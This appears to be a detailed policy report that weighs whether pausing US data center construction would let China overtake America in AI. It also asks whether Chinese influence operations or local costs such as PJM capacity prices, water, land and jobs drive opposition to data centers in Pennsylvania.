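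After the midterms, Malcolm Kenyatta, a Democratic state representative in Pennsylvania, boasted that the party had "Fetterman proofed the U.S. Senate", King reported. Fetterman soon hinted again that he might leave the party. When Fox News asked whether Van Hollen's election as leader would be a red line, he answered, "Yeah, absolutely" (Parry, 2026, *John Fetterman Signals Breaking Point With Democrats Over Van Hollen*). Van Hollen had spent the previous year pushing for aggressive regulation of AI, but Fetterman's stated objection was that Van Hollen was hostile to Israel.

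## Whether pausing data centers would cost the United States its lead

The United States would probably not lose its lead in AI within a few months if it halted data center construction, but it could if the halt lasted several years. It has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which would need roughly two to five years to catch up if the American total stopped growing. But the best Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind the best American ones, so China could conceivably take the lead in models before it matches American computing power.

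### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the lead by how many months ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, estimated the lead at about eight months. It had tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in fields such as mathematics, programming and hacking (CAISI 2026).

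CAISI combined the results using a version of item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The method assumes that

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the scores that best fitted the actual results, then compared how American and Chinese scores had risen over time. On its final scale DeepSeek V4 scored 800. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as good.

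DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Questions from public tests can end up in a model's training data, and developers like to report the tests on which they do well. CAISI works for one of the two competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

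From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap between American and Chinese models averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. This is a rough measure of the Chinese gap too, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The six to eight months mentioned in Fetterman and McCormick's June interview was therefore reasonable.

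A lead in hacking has obvious military value. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the best open-weight model trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. That month the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to have nearly caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) noted that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

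In government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On another test, the American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. The month before Fetterman shared a Bloomberg analysis of the narrowing lead, Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap at 6% for June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Such percentages are hard to interpret. A gap in test scores can shrink simply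 because both countries' models are approaching full marks, and a few points at the top of a hard test may represent many months of work.

In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said, "The gap between U.S. and Chinese models is narrow and fragile" (quoted in Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*). Two months later, the gap looked as if it might widen again because new American restrictions were delaying Chinese models. Those models could fall as much as nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

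### How much compute each country has

The American lead in compute is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That ratio of about seven to one is probably larger when counted by owner instead of location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Neither Chinese share includes computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

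The gap is even wider between the two countries' largest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A builder that stops for a year therefore falls well behind.

China's main problem is making chips. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that could do the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia will produce 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip.

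Huawei will struggle to close that gap soon. It lacks high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data as fast as the processor can use it. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Chinese factories can't fit as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

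World computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to late 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the average since 2022 at a factor of 3.3 a year. The United States gets most of the new chips, so pausing its data centers would stop most of this growth.

### Electricity

In 2024 China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States and added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50 in the United States. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time, but China still has far more room to connect large data centers.

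China needs the extra power because its chips are inefficient. Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs somewhat more than one. China's share of world AI capacity also looks larger when measured in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at around 11% on that measure, about twice the share Epoch AI finds by counting the computing power that Chinese companies own.

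Cheap, plentiful electricity lets China use worse chips, but it can't replace chips China can't make or buy. For now, electricity limits the United States more than it limits China. This slightly weakens the case against a halt, because some of the construction a halt would prevent might have had to wait for power anyway. The power constraint also makes the long-term American position less secure. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030. The commenter thought that by then China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines while the United States ran short of power.

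### How long China would need to catch up

Suppose that a halt froze American computing power while China's multiplied by *g* every year. If the United States started with *R* times as much as China, China would catch up after *t* years, when

g^t = R, so t = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. As an illustration, take R = 5. China would need 2.3 years if its computing power doubled every year, and 1.5 years if it tripled.

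The measured shares, 72% and 10%, give R = 7.2. A realistic *g* is harder to find. The world's recent growth rate, 2.6 times a year, is probably too high for China, because China can't legally buy most of the chips behind that growth.

A lower estimate comes from China's own supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's output for 2026 would add 880,000, and smuggling would add another 480,000 if it continued at its 2025 rate. China's total would then grow to about 1.7 times its end-of-2025 level, or about 1.5 times without smuggling. Both figures leave out legal imports and smaller Chinese chipmakers, so they may be somewhat low.

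| Inputs | R | g | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, China doubles every year | 5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Illustrative, China triples every year | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Measured shares, China grows as fast as the world has | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Measured shares, growth from Huawei and smuggling | 7.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Measured shares, growth from Huawei alone | 7.2 | 1.5 | 4.9 |

The last two rows are a better guide to the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill than the third row, because the bill includes an export ban. A construction halt without an export ban would be riskier, because Nvidia would look for buyers abroad for millions of chips that American customers had nowhere to install.

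The formula also assumes that China's annual additions keep growing in proportion to what it already has. If China instead added 880,000 H100-equivalents every year, it would need about 13 years. A shortage of memory or chipmaking machines could bring its growth closer to that constant rate.

### What would lengthen or shorten the time

If world computing power multiplies by 2.6 again in the coming year, about three-fifths of the total at the end of that year will be new. Much of that new computing power will go into buildings now under construction. The bill would stop work on them, but a milder law could let builders finish. One more year of American growth at that rate would delay China's catching up by 1.8 years, if China's computing power multiplied by 1.7 annually.

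Nvidia says its latest chips, called Rubin, do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. The bill leaves open whether data center owners could replace their chips. If they could, American computing power could in the best case grow about fivefold without any new building or power line. At the same Chinese growth rate, that would add about three years to the time China would need to catch up.

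Without the bill's export ban, American companies could keep growing by building data centers in other countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the ban's effect would depend partly on whether officials applied it to American-designed chips that never pass through the United States. Existing export controls often cover such chips.

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but Chinese companies could generally still rent such chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict those rentals too, while OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Chinese company Z.AI has had to delay its next flagship model. Moonshot normally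 goes about six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* presents the two measures as attacks on methods Chinese developers have long relied on.

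Looser export controls would shorten the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In the formula, such a sale would reduce *R* from 7.2 to about 2.8 and shorten the time to catch up from 3.7 years to 1.9. The United States could therefore lose as much of its lead through this one sale as through almost two years of halted construction.

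Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It drew on two estimates, one of 530,000 based on indictments and news reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, and one of 700,000 based on the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their sales. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

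In one case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Trade records also look suspicious. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Stricter enforcement would push China toward the last row of the table.

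### From compute to better models

China could take the lead in models before it matched American computing power, since its companies have stayed within months of the frontier with about a seventh as much. Suppose that the United States is *L* months ahead, that China keeps improving at its present pace, and that a halt slows American progress to a fraction *s* of that pace. China would then draw level after

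L ÷ (1 − s) months.

If China kept its current pace, it would erase the eight-month American lead estimated by CAISI in 16 months if American progress fell to half speed, and in 32 months if it fell to three-quarters speed. With Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lead, China would need eight and 16 months. The speeds are guesses, because nobody has tried such a halt.

American progress would probably not slow much at first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so they could buy or rent more of what already exists. That would leave less for other users and would work for only a few years, until the leading companies had taken most of the available capacity and their growth depended on new construction.

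Better methods also reduce the need for computing power. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers carefully selected its training data. Researchers publish many of these methods, and companies in both countries can use them. During a halt, better methods would help Chinese companies as much as American ones, and Chinese companies would also be adding chips.

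China's progress might also slow if its companies depend heavily on distilling American models. In the summer Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and the poor results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking lend some support to the charge, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The delays in November also suggest such dependence, but Chinese companies were losing access to chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

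American companies can download, study and build on Chinese open-weight models, so a Chinese advance is partly available to the United States. That access would make losing the lead less harmful in ordinary business software. It would be less reassuring in military uses, or if China stopped publishing its best models.

Most of these estimates also compare publicly released models, and the United States may be further ahead in unreleased models. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide and asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. If a company has a model several months better than the one it sells, *L* should include those months. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, but they have had more reason to release theirs quickly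 to win users.

### Do data centers decide who leads?

People who expect the United States to lose its lead under a pause generally think that compute determines how good models become. The record partly supports them, because every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 was American, and American companies had far more chips throughout. Epoch AI has warned that slower growth in computing power at the leading companies could slow improvement in their models. The Council on Foreign Relations uses similar reasoning to argue that the United States should not sell chips to Chinese companies, because more chips would help them close the gap. Anyone who accepts that argument should also expect the United States to lose ground if it stops installing chips at home.

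But the same argument makes the number of buildings less important than access to chips. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States. China could build many more and still trail if it lacked good chips to put in them. Epoch AI argues in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that for at least the next few years Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. If chips are what China lacks, Congress could do more to protect the lead by enforcing export controls than by rejecting a pause of a few months.

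Others give more weight to efficiency. Bloomberg's analysts wrote that American companies use plentiful Nvidia chips to get the best possible performance, while Chinese companies accept slightly worse performance in order to use much less computation. "Time will tell which approach yields greater results," they wrote. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. If most customers want a cheap model that is good enough, the American advantage in chips matters less.

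Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thinks companies adopt Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese open-weight models for routine analysis. A halt might push more companies toward Chinese models by making American computing power scarcer and more expensive. But building more data centers would not solve the problem if American companies kept charging high prices for closed models. Bresnick recommends that they compete on openness and cost.

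Chinese AI models are widely used but do not yet earn much money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic. They therefore have much less to spend on chips, even when they can find a seller.

Fetterman's prediction is more convincing the longer the halt and the looser the export controls. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill pairs strict export controls with a halt that could last many years. In that time the United States could well lose its lead in models, and eventually in computing power.

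### What limits Beijing has accepted

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States in some respects. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Political control was clearly one aim of the rules, which require content to reflect "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so they don't restrict the research that matters most in the AI race.

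Beijing has also endorsed some international principles. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. The following month China joined the United States, Britain and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

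None of these commitments limits how large a model a Chinese company may train or how many data centers it may build. In the 2023 initiative, China also opposed using technological monopolies to hold back other countries, an obvious reference to American export controls. In August 2025 the Chinese government published a plan to spread AI through the economy, with a target of over 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030, a sign that it is not preparing to stop.

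The Chinese government will sometimes accept less computing power in the short run. After the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Beijing restricted imports of it, probably to help China's own chipmakers. Bresnick reports early signs that Chinese officials are also debating whether to keep foreigners from using the country's most advanced models. That would limit access to Chinese AI without limiting its development.

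A joint pause might appeal to Beijing because it would stop the United States from adding to its lead, now that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But it would also lock in a U.S. lead of seven to one, and China might demand an end to export controls in return, which many members of Congress would refuse. A narrower agreement, such as one against giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building AI that nobody can shut down, would require less of both governments and build on what Xi has already accepted.

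### How a joint pause could be verified

Governments could rely largely on satellites to check a construction halt, since satellites can photograph a large data center's substations, cooling equipment and years of building work. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images, company statements, information about Huawei's chips and a model of the site's cooling equipment. Governments also have spies and better satellites than a private research group does.

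Chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling is more than five times its lowest, a difference of 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Training a very large model takes about a hundred thousand chips, so a government could hide enough of them well within that margin of error, especially if it spread them among ordinary-looking buildings. To prevent that, the two countries would need a shared register of advanced chips, starting at the few factories that can make them, and inspectors to check that each chip was at its recorded location.

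A pause on training advanced models would be harder still to verify, because the same computers can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model in their memory, so that inspectors would not have to watch continuously. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips and check that the records matched the training the developer had declared. A developer that cheated would escape detection only if none of the sampled chips held records of undeclared training, or if it had left its chips off the register.

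Such a system would need chips and software that both sides trusted. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, after American politicians had proposed adding location tracking to exported chips. American companies and the Pentagon would be just as unwilling to let Chinese inspectors near their computers. Better training methods would also weaken any limit, since developers could train a dangerous model with less and less computation.

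The United States and China could start by agreeing to stop building very large data centers, the easiest limit to verify, while they developed ways to inspect training. Neither would have to trust the other much, because each could detect renewed construction and respond within weeks, long before a new site was ready to use. Existing data centers would keep running, so the agreement would slow the AI race but not stop it.

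## Whether China or local costs drive the opposition to data centers

Chinese operators have secretly posted against American data centers, but hardly anyone seems to have seen their posts, and there is no good evidence that China created the opposition. Higher electricity bills, other local costs, and a general distrust of AI and the companies that sell it explain the opposition better. The operators' main message, that data centers raise household electricity bills, is largely true in Pennsylvania.

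### What Fetterman, Trump and McCormick allege

Fetterman has alleged that China welcomes the opposition to data centers, amplifies it and causes much of it. In July he called New York's pause a win for China, according to The Center Square's *Sen. Fetterman Backs Pres. Trump’s Stance On Data Centers*. On August 31 he wrote of the Chinese, "They foment the 'anti' argument through misinformation", which means at least that they amplify it. In early September he said that "a lot of the opposition has been driven by the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), as transcribed in Grabien's *Fetterman*. This is the boldest of the three claims, because it implies that much of the opposition would not exist without China.

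Trump is angrier in his posts but mostly claims less. On August 31 he wrote that the Chinese "can't believe it is happening", as if they were spectators. Two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026), he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said only China was happy about it, but he did not name the conspirators. McCormick was more careful than either, writing in late August that Chinese money "may be funding" groups that fight data centers. He also said communities were "rightly debating" what to build, but should rely on facts, not "Beijing's propaganda".

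Others had made the accusation months earlier. In May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The theory taking the rich by storm*). Kevin O'Leary, the television investor behind a planned data center in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that organizers of protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

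China has an obvious interest in slower American data center construction, so its government probably welcomes the opposition. The Chinese press denies that China has done anything more. In *Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China*, published in a state newspaper, Gong and Hu (2026) wrote that none of the accusers had provided "any evidence". That was untrue, because OpenAI had published some evidence three weeks earlier.

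### The covert accounts

The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location and asked for English comments to post while pretending to be Americans. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports on how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. This ties the campaign to the Chinese state but doesn't show that anyone in Beijing ordered it.

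The operators asked for comic strips about rising prices in a power grid's auctions, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. They posted the strips on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned. It found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

On August 27, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Walker (2026) reported in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* that only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy. X did not explain how it had linked the accounts to China or how many people had seen the posts.

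Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The campaign may have been somewhat larger, because his search could have missed posts without the hashtag. Some of the posts had also appeared in OpenAI's report, so X and OpenAI were probably describing the same campaign. X's announcement of the campaign drew 3.2 million views, far more than the posts themselves.

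Such campaigns usually fail this badly. Renée DiResta, who used to investigate them at Stanford, warns in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In 2022 she and her colleagues examined six Chinese and Iranian networks that had tried to influence that year's midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 times on Twitter, and 84% of the posts got no likes.

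The research firm Graphika found a wider effort, with 119 fake accounts on ten platforms, and linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese state-affiliated operation, according to Radio Big Boy (2026). FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, pointed out that Spamouflage's operators posed as Texans in 2022 to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants that would have competed with China's. China therefore has a motive and a precedent for trying to obstruct American data centers.

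### True stories from foreign media

Other evidence concerns China's official media, which operate openly. In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), the commercial intelligence firm Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June, or about four a day. They included about 46 Chinese articles that contrasted China's success in building computing infrastructure with American failure.

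Some of the most alarming material Alethea collected did not come from China. A Russian operation invented an earthquake warning about a data center in Armenia. Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma", which Alethea traced to Bangladesh, posted AI-generated pictures of hated data centers. 404 Media describes such pages as spam farms that make money from advertising and links, so their owners probably chose data centers because Americans were already angry about them.

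Fetterman's term "misinformation" also describes little of this material. Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples were translations, reposts or rewrites of work by American journalists and researchers, including thermal footage first shown on PBS. What the Chinese operators posted about electricity prices was largely accurate, but they deceived people about who they were. Alethea says they made one comic strip look like the work of a Maryland news outlet.

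Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on the subject came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centers. That is true of OpenAI and X, but not of Graphika or Alethea. Alethea sells protection against such campaigns, so it has a reason to find them alarming, but it says foreign governments "did not create this grievance". It told Richards it had not tried to measure the campaigns' impact.

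### Money and protest groups

A foreign government could have more influence by paying local activists than by running bots. In June, Cotton (2026), the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology businessman in Shanghai who funds a network of left-wing American nonprofits. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* that Cotton called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". Cotton also complained that nobody in the network had been charged with failing to register as a foreign agent.

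Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports and accepts that groups in such networks, along with many angry residents, helped block data centers in one or two places. This is better evidence of an effect than anything about bots, but it concerns very few projects, and a donor who sympathizes with Beijing may be spending his own money for his own reasons.

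Reporters who looked for direct Chinese payments found little evidence of them. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) called the evidence for a coordinated Chinese campaign "thin", and experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted the funding claims. O'Leary's allies suspected a Utah group, which asked local people for donations in a video with a hammer and sickle.

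The accusation can affect people who have never dealt with China. In September the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public demonstrations must notify the government or risk prosecution. Klippenstein reads this as a threat to opponents of AI because Trump had warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware two days earlier. The department did not mention any particular protests, so Klippenstein is inferring the target, but protesters might reasonably worry about the warning.

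### Did China change many minds?

Opposition has grown too fast and too widely for the known campaigns to explain it. In August 2025, the climate news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on a data center near their homes. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. A University of Pennsylvania survey found 61% opposition to new local data centers in early August, up 12 percentage points from February and March. That increase represents about 30 million adults. Linvill found 90 posts, which nobody had read. Even if he missed 99% of the campaign, 9,000 posts with so few readers could not have shifted opinion that much.

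Republicans have also acted against data centers without prompting from the left. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze construction there in August. When asked on Fox News whether China was behind the concerns, he said China was trying to influence the debate. But he said he had listened to constituents and "none of that has anything to do with China."

Owen (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* that actors linked to the CCP have "aggressively amplified" opponents of data centers while Beijing subsidizes its own data centers. These actors have certainly tried to amplify the opposition, and Fetterman could defend "foment" on that basis. But to defend "driven by the CCP", he would need evidence that China changed what many Americans think, and neither he nor anyone else has produced it.

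### How data centers raise electricity bills in Pennsylvania

PJM Interconnection runs the electric grid in Pennsylvania and all or part of 12 other states. Besides paying power plants for electricity, it pays them to promise that they will be available when demand is highest. It sets that price through capacity auctions, which work roughly as follows:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve.
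2. Owners of power plants offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept.
3. PJM takes the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays all of them the price of the most expensive one it needs.
4. PJM charges the companies that supply electricity according to their customers' demand at peak times, and they recover the cost from customers.

Because everyone pays the same price, a little extra demand can cost other customers a lot. Suppose that 100 power plants can meet a region's demand at $50 each, and a new data center requires one more plant, which costs $300. All 101 plants now receive $300, so the total rises from $5,000 to $30,300. The data center pays $300 of that, and the other customers pay $30,000, six times as much as before for the same amount of power.

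Something like this has happened in PJM. The table shows the price in most of the region for each year beginning in June. The 2024 price was somewhat higher in central and eastern Pennsylvania. The last column is a rough estimate for a household that uses two kilowatts when the grid is busiest.

| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt per day | Household's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2 |
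| 2025 | $270 | $16 |
| 2026 | $329 | $20 |
| 2027 | $333 | $20 |
| 2028 | $325 | $20 |

The price has since leveled off only because of a cap. Energy Central's *PJM's Market Design, Leadership Questioned After Recent Capacity Auction* credits the cap mostly to Governor Shapiro. Without it, the auction for 2026 would have cost about $3.2 billion more.

Data centers caused only part of the increase. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to them, or 38%, and $29.4 billion over the last four auctions, or 46%, according to BTW Media. For the household in the table, 38% of the monthly charge is between $7 and $8. The effect on a bill varies by state, utility and customer, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026). PJM (2026) says some suppliers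 also own power plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't pay the auction price for all their capacity.

Businesses face higher costs too. An energy executive estimated in Utility Dive that the monthly capacity charge for a factory that uses 10 megawatts will probably rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to about $70,000 in 2028.

Most of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In the auction for 2027, the monitor traced $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in data center costs to sites that developers hadn't built but might open in time, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid largely for nothing. Because unbuilt sites account for most of the costs, a construction halt could lower future capacity prices considerably, though customers would still owe the prices already set through May 2029.

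Pennsylvania produces more electricity than it uses, but its power plants sell into the same market as those in Virginia and Ohio, so its households pay for growth in demand at data centers hundreds of miles away. For the same reason, halting data center construction in Pennsylvania alone would have little effect on the state's electricity bills.

PJM agrees that data centers are part of the problem. It obtained 6,517 megawatts less capacity for 2027 than its reliability standard requires, and blamed the shortfall on "an unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain delays. The comic strips that the Chinese operators ordered made much the same point.

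### Water, land and noise

Fetterman's claim about water is better supported. In his early September remarks, he said that data centers consume "maybe one tenth of 1%", compared with almonds and other parts of the economy. He did not specify what this was a percentage of, but the comparison with almonds suggests he meant water.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023. By comparison, California's almond orchards use more than a trillion gallons a year. The country withdraws roughly 118 trillion gallons a year from rivers, aquifers and the sea, and consumes perhaps a third of it, mostly through evaporation. Data centers' on-site use was therefore about 0.04% of national consumption, and even if that share has doubled since, Fetterman's figure is about right. But the laboratory estimated that the power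 plants supplying data centers consumed another 211 billion gallons in 2023. Including that water raises the share to about 0.6%, six times Fetterman's figure.

A national percentage also doesn't show the effect on a town with one reservoir. A large data center that cools its computers by evaporating water can use several million gallons on a hot day, about as much as tens of thousands of people use at home. Developers can install sealed cooling systems that need much less water but usually more electricity, which can make the power problem slightly worse. Pennsylvania probably has enough water for most sites, as Fetterman suggested when he called it "water rich".

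He also called the state "land rich," and most data centers do occupy far less land than farms. But there are exceptions. O'Leary's project in Utah, for example, would cover 40,000 acres, slightly more than the city of Pittsburgh. The largest proposed data centers would need up to 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than twice Utah's peak demand, according to Deseret News (2026).

Noise mostly affects the nearest neighbors, who hear cooling fans day and night and diesel generators during tests or power cuts. The noise may matter more to them than anything else about the project, but no national statistic measures it. 404 Media also found people who worried about the quality of the promised jobs and, in one Michigan township, about becoming a target in a future war.

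### Jobs, taxes and the $90 billion

On August 31 Trump promised communities that accept data centers "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and in 2024 its legislature's audit commission found that a typical one employs up to 1,500 workers at the height of its 12 to 18 months of construction, but only about 50 afterward. A region that keeps building data centers can provide steady work for electricians and pipefitters, which helps explain why building trades unions often support the industry.

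Amazon promised 1,250 permanent jobs when it announced its $20 billion plan for Pennsylvania in 2025, or one for every $16 million. Few other industries spend so much per job, mainly because most of the money goes into chips and other equipment made elsewhere.

Taxes may be a greater benefit. In one Virginia locality, data centers provided 31% of local revenue. But Virginia's local governments can tax the computers inside, while Pennsylvania's generally tax only land and buildings, so a Pennsylvania township should expect much less. In 2022 Pennsylvania also began exempting qualifying data centers' equipment from its 6% sales tax, which saves a company $600 million on $10 billion worth of servers. The state gets nothing in return for that money if the company would have built there anyway, but if the exemption attracted the company, the state still gains the company's other taxes.

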